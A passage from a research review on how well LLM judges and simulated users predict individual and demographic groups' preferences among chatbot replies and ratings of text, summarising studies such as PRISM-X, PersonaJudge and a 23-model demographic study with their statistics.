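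The four models' replies may also have differed too little in their values for the topic to matter, as with the original PRISM replies. People gave higher ratings to replies that were more specific, more agreeable, warmer and longer, while whether a reply took a position made no measurable difference. The models' relative popularity was also much the same on every topic. If people mostly choose by length and warmth, a judge's task is similar for contentious topics such as abortion and everyday ones such as pasta.

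The unguided conversations are not a factual baseline either. In the original study, Kirk and colleagues found that unguided prompts were most strongly associated with popular culture, recipes and travel recommendations. These subjects are less contentious than immigration, but they still involve matters of taste, such as which film to watch. In PRISM-X, the models' replies were most opinionated in unguided conversations, scoring 4.82 out of 10, and least opinionated in controversial ones, at 3.95. The topic test therefore compares everyday conversation with conversation about values, emotions and controversy, and can't show whether judges do better on questions with a correct answer.

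Topic may affect what simulated users write more than how they rank replies. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that the knowledge expressed in simulated messages was closer to that of real users on branding and job applications than on general health and governance. Even on job applications, one simulator left out personal details that real users gave, such as information about past clients and coworkers.

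### How much accuracy varies between people

In the same analysis, little of the variation in τ came from some participants being consistently harder to predict than others. The share due to stable differences between people, called the intraclass correlation, was 0.07 for the judge and 0.05 for the simulated user, or 0.08 when the simulated user started from the person's own message. The remaining variation, more than 90%, was between rankings by the same person.

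Some of this is unavoidable with four items. A single τ can take only seven values, and random guessing alone gives it a variance of 0.24, which is also the variance within people for the judge. Averaging several rankings helps, but four is not many. If ρ is the intraclass correlation and each person gives *k* rankings, the share of variation in people's averages that reflects stable differences is

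*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With four rankings per person and a correlation of 0.07 between the prediction scores for a person's rankings, stable differences between people account for 23% of the variation in their average scores. A list of the worst-predicted individuals in PRISM-X would therefore consist mostly of people whose rankings happened to be hard to guess. Raising the share to 80% would take about 53 rankings per person.

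The judge can predict some people better than others even when the intraclass correlation is low. The figures for the judge imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 in people's underlying τ. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the judge would order between 54% and 68% of pairs correctly for about two-thirds of people.

It also doesn't rule out a large accuracy gap for a small group. If all the stable variation came from a difference between two groups of equal size, the gap in correctly ordered pairs could be at most about 13 percentage points. If it came from a difference between a tenth of the participants and everyone else, the gap could reach about 22 points. Both numbers are upper limits, not estimates of the actual gap.

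### No accuracy figures for demographic groups

PRISM-X does not report the simulations' accuracy by age, race, religion, education or country. Researchers could easily calculate it by matching each participant's demographics, which are in the public PRISM data, to the human and simulated rankings. The variances above indicate roughly how precise the results would be.

| Group | Returning participants | Approximate margin of error, in percentage points |
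|---|---|---|
| White | 336 | ±1.5 |
| Black | 50 | ±4 |
| Aged 65 or over | 44 | ±4 |
| Asian | 29 | ±5 |
| Muslim | 8 | ±10 |

The margins apply to the share of correctly ordered pairs, and they are slightly too narrow because the simulation covered only 497 of the 530 people. A gap of five points between Black and White participants would be just large enough to detect. For Muslims, even a large gap could be due to chance. The sample also provides little evidence about Africa as a whole, since 47 of the 49 participants born there came from South Africa.

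### Position bias

Some of the simulations' errors came from the order in which the models appeared, not from the person being simulated. The team shuffled the models, so each position should have contained the favourite about 25% of the time. People came close to this, with a slight preference for the last position, but GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first.

| Source of the ranking | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
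|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Persona-conditioned judge | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The judge's instructions told it not to let the order affect its ranking, which evidently was not enough.

This bias limits accuracy. With a random order, the person's favourite is in the last position in about a quarter of trials. The simulated user chose the last position in only 7.2% of trials, so it must have missed the favourite in at least 18% of all trials. For the judge, the minimum is 10%.

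Shuffling stops the bias from favouring any one model in the overall results, but each individual prediction still depends partly on the order. For individual predictions, it is better to run each judgment four times, rotating the models so that each appears once in every position, and average the rankings. This takes four times as much compute.

### Topics that simulated users avoid

Simulated users can also leave out the conversations in which their predictions most need checking. The team grouped opening messages by subject and found some subjects that only people raised, including abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and immigration to the United Kingdom. People also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The simulated users tended to raise familiar policy debates about remote work, work–life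 balance and universal basic income. The team attributes these differences to GPT-4o's training data and to safety training that discourages models from raising politically sensitive subjects.

The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the participants did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, so a test that relies on them will cover a narrower range of concerns than real users have. This probably affects some groups more than others. Leaving out abortion, for instance, would affect Americans most, since they raised it most often in the original PRISM conversations.

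Even when simulated users started from the participant's own opening message, they identified the participant's favourite model only about 32% of the time, so choosing the wrong subject does not explain most of their errors. Their later messages also differed from the participants'. GPT-5.4 gave human messages an average of 7.28 for naturalness on a 10-point scale and simulated ones 2.27. Simulated users agreed with and praised the models more, and they often repeated details from their profiles. The models in turn gave them more opinionated and specific replies than they gave people, so simulated users were probably ranking the models on replies that the real person would not have received.

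### Combining persona ratings with human ratings

Persona ratings can still be useful alongside a smaller number of human ratings. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for when the available raters differ from the people of interest. For example, a company might want to know how its older users would rate a chatbot but have mostly young paid raters.

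The method first trains a statistical model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the text and the persona rating. It applies that model to the people of interest, then corrects the result using the model's errors on the human raters. Raters who resemble the people of interest count for more in the correction. For an average rating, the estimate is

estimate = average prediction for the people of interest + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) among the raters.

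Suppose 75% of a chatbot's users are over 50 but only 25% of the raters are. The model predicts that users will give an average rating of 70. Among the raters, its predictions are 4 points too high for people over 50 and 1 point too high for everyone else. An unweighted correction subtracts 1.75 points, giving 68.25. Weighting the raters to match the users subtracts 3.25 points, giving 66.75.

The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate can remain valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. It corrects for systematic errors in the persona ratings and for differences between the raters and the people of interest. It also corrects for raters dropping out, if their recorded characteristics and the texts they saw explain who drops out.

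Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on DICES, a collection of human ratings of how harmful chatbot conversations are. They varied the mismatch between raters, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to human ratings. Averaging the persona ratings alone gave an estimate that was off by 0.34 points on a four-point scale, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average. The doubly robust estimate was off by 0.02 points, and its intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, still short of 95%. In a similar test based on PRISM conversations, the intervals contained the true average 93% of the time, but GPT-5 had generated the ratings that stood in for human ones, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work for PRISM's actual participants.

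The correction depends on people with the same recorded characteristics giving the same ratings, on average, whether or not they are in the rater sample. This could fail if the data record only people's religion and religious people who do paid online research are less devout than other religious people. The method also needs raters from every group of interest. The estimate becomes imprecise when a group has only a few raters, because each counts heavily, and weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters. Even a perfect correction would apply only to summaries of many ratings, such as a group's average or spread, and would not show which of two replies a particular user would choose.

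## Which annotators PersonaJudge found hardest to imitate

PRISM-X collected only four rankings per person, too few to show which people are consistently hard to predict. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 judgments per person on each task and looked for annotators' habits associated with the model judge's errors. The judge saw examples of each person's past judgments instead of a demographic profile.

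The study involved 32 professional data annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, and could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, including ten who did both, and three people judged each of its 700 conversations. The two tasks produced 4,200 judgments. Unlike PRISM participants, these annotators judged replies to other people's questions.

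### Learning from past judgments

Of each person's 100 judgments, 40 were used as examples and 60 for testing. The judge made each prediction in two steps. The first prompt contained one, two, four or eight past judgments, labeled only "preference" or "no preference", and the judge predicted whether the person would prefer one of the two replies. If it predicted a preference, a second prompt showed which replies the person had chosen before, and the judge predicted which one they would choose now. Otherwise, the prediction was neutral.

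Some prompts also included a record of the person's clicks, scrolling and pauses, or the reasons they gave aloud while watching a replay of their session. He and colleagues tested every combination with four older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. The table shows averages over the models and the numbers of examples. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

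| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (unconditioned judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons improved accuracy most, while interface records lowered it whether or not spoken reasons were included. He and colleagues suggest that clicks reflect preferences too indirectly, and that summaries such as total reading time might work better than raw events. Spoken reasons are slow to collect, though, because annotators took about a minute to judge a pair and another five to explain the judgment.

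The best overall configuration was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight past judgments and the reasons for them. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model without personal data, and 55.8% on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8 points. The harmlessness gain is probably an overestimate, because this configuration had the highest harmlessness score of the 64 tested on the same items. After correcting for multiple comparisons, He and colleagues found significant gains in only three configurations on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

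Some of the benefit came from using the annotator's own examples. With those examples, accuracy was 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, but it fell to 45.0% and 47.1% when they were swapped for a different annotator's. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) also supports using a person's own judgments. It describes a system that put raters' past labels in the prompt and won a competition that included predicting how individuals label sarcasm and irony.

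### A few annotators gained most

Averaged over all configurations, accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% across annotators on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. Some of that spread is chance, because each person had 60 test items. The selection of items alone would give a single configuration's score a standard deviation of about 6 points, and averaging over configurations removes only part of this variation because they all used the same items. The observed standard deviation across annotators was 5 points on harmlessness and 8 on helpfulness.

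Without personal examples, the judge's accuracy on harmlessness varied much more, from 12.1% to 62.5%. The table shows three of the annotators who did both tasks, with scores averaged over the four models.

| Annotator | Harmlessness: without examples | Harmlessness: with examples | Helpfulness: without examples | Helpfulness: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12.1% | 53.1% | 25.0% | 44.2% |
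| 4 | 21.3% | 44.5% | 35.0% | 42.3% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% |

Annotators 17 and 4 account for the entire average gain in harmlessness accuracy from showing the judge each annotator's past judgments. Without these two annotators, the past judgments would have lowered average accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell for 11 of the 21 annotators. Past judgments therefore mainly helped with people whom the unconditioned judge had predicted very badly.

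Individual results also depended heavily on which examples the judge saw, because He and colleagues drew them only once per configuration. For annotator 4, average accuracy on harmlessness was 20% with one example, 55% with two, 41% with four and 61% with eight.

### Neutral answers

Most of the unconditioned judge's worst failures probably came from people's neutral answers. People chose neutral in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments, but none of the four models chose it more than 4% of the time without examples. A judge that rarely chooses neutral will be wrong about nearly every answer from someone who usually chooses it.

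Examples reduced this problem, but the judge still correctly predicted only 35.6% of neutral answers on harmlessness and 24.2% on helpfulness, compared with between 55% and 68% of answers that favoured one reply. On helpfulness, the judge was less accurate for people who chose neutral more often, with a correlation of −0.89. On harmlessness the correlation was only −0.27, too weak to distinguish from zero with 21 people. Neutral was the most common answer on harmlessness, so choosing it often did not make a person unusual.

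The way He and colleagues selected examples may have made neutral answers harder to predict. In the first step, they balanced neutral answers and preferences wherever possible. A judge would see the same half-and-half mix for someone who chooses neutral 80% of the time and someone who chooses it 10% of the time, so it could not learn how often either person does so.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models examples that roughly preserved each rater's own mix of labels. In one task, four raters scored how closely two sentences matched in meaning, from −5 to +5. One rater used 0 far more than the others, and models shown ten of that rater's past scores tended to predict 0 often too. The models never predicted 0 for two raters who rarely used it. Four raters are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a judge can learn a rater's habit of giving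 neutral answers if its examples show that habit.

On items where at least two of the three annotators agreed, always predicting a person's most common answer would have been right 50.2% of the time on harmlessness, while PersonaJudge was right 49.0% of the time. On helpfulness, PersonaJudge did better, at 52.7% against 46.4% for this simple rule. Across all items, however, its advantage over the rule was not statistically significant.

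### Why difficulty did not carry over between tasks

For the ten people who did both tasks, PersonaJudge's accuracy on one task correlated only weakly with its accuracy on the other (0.18). How often they chose neutral was much more consistent between tasks, with a correlation of 0.73. He and colleagues conclude that choosing neutral is a lasting habit whose effect on accuracy depends on the task. Annotator 17 fits this account. PersonaJudge predicted this person's harmlessness answers second best of the 21 annotators, but their helpfulness answers were among the seven it predicted worst.

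Ten people are too few to establish the contrast, however. The 95% ranges overlap considerably, at roughly −0.51 to 0.73 for the first correlation and 0.18 to 0.93 for the second.

Difficulty did carry over between tasks for the unconditioned judge, whose scores for the same ten people had a correlation of about 0.81. This makes sense if the main difficulty was annotators' stable habit of answering neutral, which the judge almost never predicted. Personal examples corrected much more of that error on harmlessness than on helpfulness, which would explain why the correlation fell when they were added.

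### Disagreement with the majority

The other predictor of difficulty was how often an annotator disagreed with the majority of the others. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Allowing for neutral answers changed these to −0.58 and −0.43, the second just short of statistical significance. He and colleagues infer that judges imitate people with clear, conventional preferences more easily than people with idiosyncratic ones.

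A judge that predicted the majority answer would produce the same pattern, even if every dissenter had consistent preferences that a better judge could learn.

To test whether PersonaJudge was just predicting the majority answer, He and colleagues looked at items where a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators. This happened 20.2% of the time on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. A judge that always predicted the majority would get all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 36.7% right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, so it was not just predicting the majority, but random guessing would get 33.3%. The published figures imply that it did considerably better when people agreed with the majority, getting about 52% right on harmlessness and 58% on helpfulness.

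The researchers also found that when PersonaJudge rejected the majority answer on these items, it chose the person's actual answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two remaining answers. This is limited evidence of individual prediction, because a judge that has no information about the person might also do better than chance. For example, if two annotators call a pair equal and the third prefers a slightly clearer reply, such a judge might also choose the clearer reply. The swap test is more convincing because it keeps the item and the model the same and changes only whose examples the judge is given. In that test, the benefit of using the person's own examples was about three to four points.

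Carelessness is another possible explanation, since someone who answers at random will often disagree with other annotators. He and colleagues did not ask annotators to repeat any judgments, so self-consistency can't be used to distinguish careless people from those with unusual but stable preferences. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree more with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders. Models may favour common answers, but voting also removes some of each coder's random error, which could explain the result too.

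Researchers can make simulated users' preferences perfectly consistent, which rules out carelessness as the reason some are hard to predict. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested trained reward models on such users. A standard reward model was right 56.7% of the time for the 15% with the least common preferences, compared with 87.9% for the rest. A personalised reward model narrowed the gap, scoring 70.3% and 89.3%. Rare preferences alone can therefore make people harder to predict, at least for models trained mostly on other people's choices. The size of the gap is weak evidence about real users, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the data unbalanced.

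Models can still learn unusual preferences with enough data. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. A model trained only on that user's choices did well, though it had far more data than the eight examples in PersonaJudge's longest prompts. A model trained on everyone's choices failed for that user, and a personalised model that also learned from the other users recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

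Results from real users are less clear. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model was 65.3% accurate on PRISM, and 65.2% accurate when small groups of users counted as much as large ones. This does not directly contradict the results on dissent, because users in small groups don't necessarily disagree with the majority about a given pair of replies.

### Inferring a persona from past choices

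A judge can also turn past choices into a written description of the person. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, developed a method that does this in three steps:

1. A model guesses which of two replies a user preferred and explains why, and the method keeps explanations that led to correct guesses.
2. The model writes a short persona from those explanations.
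3. The method selects the past choices that best help it predict the user's other choices.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real choices between chatbot replies, from 89 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, and 378 PRISM participants. They excluded pairs on which five language models all agreed, which left mostly hard cases. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and just over one for PRISM.

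| What the judge received | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic profile | Not tested | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Past choices improved accuracy, but the written persona added nothing for this model. One reason may be that the personas were rather generic. When GPT-4o-mini compared them with what PRISM participants said they wanted from an AI system, it judged 56% to be a strong match for the right person and about 46% for a randomly chosen one.

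Each additional past choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena. Additional choices did not help on PRISM, perhaps because participants made many of their choices within the same few conversations. Even the best of these judges, given a handful of one person's choices, was less accurate than a reward model trained on many users' choices with no personal information. The reward model scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM.

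Ryan and colleagues do not report accuracy by demographic group, but they checked whether people with similar demographics received similar personas and found no clear clusters. The paper by He and colleagues does not break down its results by group either, so it is unknown whether the annotators who often dissented or answered neutral had anything else in common.

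## Race, education, age and gender in judgments of offensive, polite and intimate text

Ratings of short texts provide clearer evidence about demographic groups, because several people can rate the same text and researchers can record who gave each rating. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used such ratings to test 23 open-weight models. The 971 raters scored English texts on five-point scales, and each text received about six ratings.

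| Task | Texts | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| How offensive is this Reddit comment? | 1,500 | 251 |
| How polite is this workplace email? | 3,718 | 483 |
| How intimate is this Twitter post? | 1,992 | 237 |

The study measured group-level accuracy only in rating texts. A judge that mispredicts how offensive Black readers find a comment may also mispredict which chatbot reply a Black user would prefer, but the study did not test this.

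Each profile gave one or two facts about a rater's gender, age, race or education, such as being White and 35 to 39 years old. The model then chose among five lettered ratings, and the researchers used the probabilities of the five letters as the predicted distribution of ratings. They compared this with the ratings from people who fitted the profile, then did the same for a judge given no profile. The 23 models were 12 instruction-tuned models and the base versions of 11 of them.

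The researchers left out groups with too few raters, including non-binary people, Hispanic people, people without a high-school diploma and people aged 70 or over. The results therefore omit some of the groups that judges might predict worst.

### Earth mover's distance

SimBench's measure, total variation distance, captures the share of answers a prediction misplaces, but not how far off they are. On a rating scale, predicting "very offensive" for someone who answered "not offensive at all" is a worse mistake than predicting "slightly offensive". Occhipinti and colleagues therefore used the earth mover's distance, which weights each misplaced share of the ratings by how many steps it would have to move.

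Let *P*₁ be the share of people who chose the lowest rating, *P*₂ the share who chose either of the lowest two, and so on, and let *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on be the predicted shares. On a five-point scale, the distance is

EMD = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|,

and the similarity score is

*s* = 1 − EMD/4.

The largest possible distance is 4, which occurs when everyone chose one end of the scale and the model predicted the other. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible prediction to 1 for a perfect one.

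One comment in the study criticised laws about what women can do with their bodies. Of the four men who rated it, two gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. The table compares their ratings with Llama 70B's prediction when it was given a profile describing a man.

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 70B with the male profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
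| Difference | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.35, so *s* is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. The profile helped, since the model's prediction without one scores 0.76 against the same four men. Of the four women who also rated the comment, two chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. Their average was the same as the men's, so comparing averages would have missed the difference between the groups. The female profile improved the score only from 0.64 to 0.67.

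Most effects in the study are much smaller than these. A 0.025 change in the score is equivalent to moving 10% of the ratings by one step.

### Which groups judges match without a profile

Without persona conditioning, every model came closest to college-educated raters on average over the three tasks. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones also matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. These gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the ratings by one step. Gender made almost no difference, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models generally came closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models came closest to the youngest.

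These defaults were less uniform within each task. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models best matched people with a high-school education or less, and the models' average gap between White and Black raters fell to 0.023. On politeness, half of the 12 models best matched Asian raters.

The larger racial gap in base models does not show that these models are more biased, because the number of people who rated each text differed between groups. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from the POPQUORN dataset. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei, 2023) describes its raters as representative of the American population by sex, age and race. POPQUORN's Reddit comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each. In a sample of those ratings, about 75% came from White raters, 12% from Black raters and 7% from Asian raters. At those rates, a typical comment would have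 six or seven ratings from White people, one from a Black person and often none from an Asian person.

Having so few ratings lowers the score even when the prediction is correct. Suppose a group's members are evenly divided among the five ratings and a judge predicts exactly that. The prediction scores 1 when compared with a very large number of raters from the group, but averages 0.60 when compared with a single rater chosen at random.

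To correct for differences in the number of raters per group, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, so most of the original gap reflected the number of raters. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but they still favoured White raters in every model. The direction of the racial gap in instruction-tuned models is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

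Comparing predictions with individual ratings avoids much of the problem, because a small group then makes the estimate less precise without making the group's average score worse. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, made this comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also using POPQUORN. Without profiles, the models' ratings were further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters', by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. Neither model had a significant gap for Asian raters or by gender.

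Age may matter more than race in that analysis. On offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, so a 40-year difference would add roughly 0.4 points, though this figure is uncertain because of rounding. On politeness, the models were furthest from people who had not finished high school, but that result comes from only 76 ratings. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that these groups may be underrepresented in the training data, but their experiment did not test this.

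In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) also found that nine older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came closer to White raters' average scores than to Black or Asian raters' on both politeness and offensiveness. Most also came closer to women's scores than to men's on politeness. The racial gaps are probably overstated, because an average of one or two ratings is noisy and harder to predict. These results are not independent of those from the other two studies, because all three used POPQUORN.

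*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The models' ratings correlated less with Black raters' average ratings than with White raters' in all five datasets. This was the only racial or gender gap that appeared in all five. In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters' averages. The gap was smaller in a Berkeley hate-speech dataset, where the correlations were 0.47 and 0.42.

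Race and gender, however, explained very little about whether a model agreed with a particular person. A statistical model with only those two traits had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of explanatory power) of 0.015. This rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added how much raters disagreed about the text, how readily the person called texts offensive, and how closely the person agreed with others in their group. Some of these factors may be part of how groups differ, so controlling for them could hide a real demographic effect.

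### Women and men judging sexism

Judgments of sexism show a gender gap that is mostly absent from the offensiveness ratings. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025), five models labelled 7,958 tweets as sexist or not. Tweets that described or criticised sexism also counted as sexist. Six people had labelled each tweet, split equally by gender and across three age groups, so differences in group size can't explain the gap.

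All five models agreed more with women than with men about which tweets were sexist. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.365 with women and 0.325 with men, and the other models had similar gaps. Men and women agreed with each other, at 0.477, more than any model agreed with either. Women and men called almost the same share of tweets sexist, so the gap must come from which tweets they labeled that way. Women may also have agreed more with one another, which would make them easier for any judge to match.

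Age had no consistent effect. GPT-3.5 and Mistral agreed most with people aged 46 or over, Qwen with those aged 23 to 45, and GPT-4o with those aged 18 to 22. These differences, together with the split between base and instruction-tuned models, suggest that no single age group is the best match for language models in general.

### What adding a profile changes

In the 23-model study, adding a profile improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 instruction-tuned ones. The base models gained 0.014 on average. The instruction-tuned models' average barely changed, but their scores rose for some groups and fell for others. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) warns that adding demographics to simulated survey respondents can similarly shift errors between groups while overall agreement looks stable.

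Profiles improved base models' predictions for every racial, gender and education group. In instruction-tuned models, they improved predictions for White people, men, and people with college degrees or a high-school education or less, but worsened them for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black raters. The groups with losses are not well described as minorities, since women are about half the raters and people with graduate degrees are not a disadvantaged group.

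Most of the harm came from offensiveness:

| Profile given to instruction-tuned models | Change in score on offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Black woman | −0.087 |
| Black | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |

The loss for Black women is equivalent to moving about 35% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. On intimacy, only the Black profile caused a reliable loss, of 0.018. On politeness, none of the profiles for Black people, Asian people or women caused a loss.

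The scarcity of minority ratings matters less here than in the comparison between groups, because the predictions with and without a profile are compared with the same human ratings. It still limits how far the result applies to other people. If Black people made up the same share of the offensiveness raters as of the sampled ratings, there were only about 30 of them, including perhaps 15 women. The published 95% interval for Black women, −0.132 to −0.051, probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers estimated it by resampling the raters of each text. When only one Black woman rated a text, resampling always returns the same person.

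Earlier models were just as inconsistent, but on different tasks. Sun and colleagues found that naming the raters' group in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness scores and had no effect on GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness scores. GPT-3.5's results are harder to interpret because it refused relatively often to rate offensive text, particularly when the prompt named a group such as Black people.

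An attribute can also improve predictions overall while making them worse for a small group. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available attributes on five smaller open-weight models. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that improved any model's agreement with individual raters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, from 0.205 to 0.256. This result may still be consistent with the 23-model study, because most of the raters were White and a gain for them could outweigh a loss for Black raters.

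Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that a profile with every available attribute was not the best choice on any of their five tasks. When profiles helped, they usually worked best with one to three attributes. On politeness, adding race alone reduced Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. They also could not predict which attributes would help from how strongly each one affected human ratings, but this was a weak test because some tasks had as few as five attributes.

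Age affects people's ratings more than it affects judges' scores. In a sample from POPQUORN, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that human ratings of politeness and offensiveness differed most between age groups. In the 23-model study, however, no age profile reliably changed instruction-tuned judges' scores.

### Why a profile can make predictions worse

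A useful profile should change the judge's ratings by about as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone else's. To test this, Occhipinti and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where one step of the original scale equals 0.25. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall human average, and how far the profile moved the ratings of instruction-tuned judges.

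| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: profile | Politeness: people | Politeness: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but the Black profile exaggerated the difference by about 50%. The female profile raised the ratings by 0.039, even though women's average rating was almost the same as the overall average. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these errors as stereotypes, in which the judge overestimates how much offence the named group takes.

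Overshooting alone would not make the predictions worse, though. A judge whose average matched the overall human average without the profile would be 0.052 below Black raters' average. With the profile, it would be 0.028 above, which is closer. Adding the profile moves a judge's average further from Black raters' average only if the judge started more than 0.012 above the overall human average.

Instruction-tuned judges seem to have rated text as too offensive even before they were given a profile. Across judges and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more the score fell (correlation −0.93). A profile that implied greater sensitivity therefore added to an existing error. The base models' ratings also started too high, but most profiles lowered them, which improved the scores.

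Politeness shows the opposite effect. Judges without a profile gave an average rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people, so almost any increase brought them closer to people's ratings. Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but the Asian profile raised the judges' ratings. That change was in the wrong direction relative to other groups, but it brought the judges closer to Asian raters' average of about 0.55. A better score therefore does not show that the judge has learned anything about the group.

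The sexism study has a similar result. Giving GPT-4 a female persona raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, but also raised its agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.360. The male persona raised agreement with men only to 0.336. In three of the five models, the female persona matched men better than the male persona did. The persona seems to have changed how the models labelled tweets in general, which happened to raise agreement with both groups.

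The simulated survey respondents that Chen and colleagues tested exaggerated group differences and sometimes produced differences that did not exist among real people. These false differences appeared in up to 41% of cases on questions about values, much like the one the female profile produced on offensiveness.

Safety training might explain part of the overshoot on offensive text. Developers train models to be cautious about insults, and a prompt that combines an insulting comment with a marginalised identity might make them even more cautious. Sun and colleagues raise the related possibility that safety measures weaken the effect of naming a group. Refusal can't explain the 23-model results, because instruction-tuned models put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five ratings, and profiles barely changed that share. But a model could respond cautiously by choosing a higher rating.

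A placebo profile can help separate the effect of a particular identity from the effect of having any profile. Schäfer and colleagues gave models irrelevant details such as a house number, a zodiac sign and a favourite colour. These changed the ratings about as much as real demographics did, and sometimes more, especially for offensiveness. The changes did not depend systematically on which details the model received. Occhipinti and colleagues had no such control, so some of the gain in base models may have come from the longer prompt.

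### The case that instruction tuning is responsible

Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects. Their best evidence comes from 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, because both models in a pair share the same pretraining. Profiles helped the base models with every group but helped the instruction-tuned models with only some. Instruction tuning also seems to change the models' default, since the group they match best shifts from the oldest raters to the youngest.

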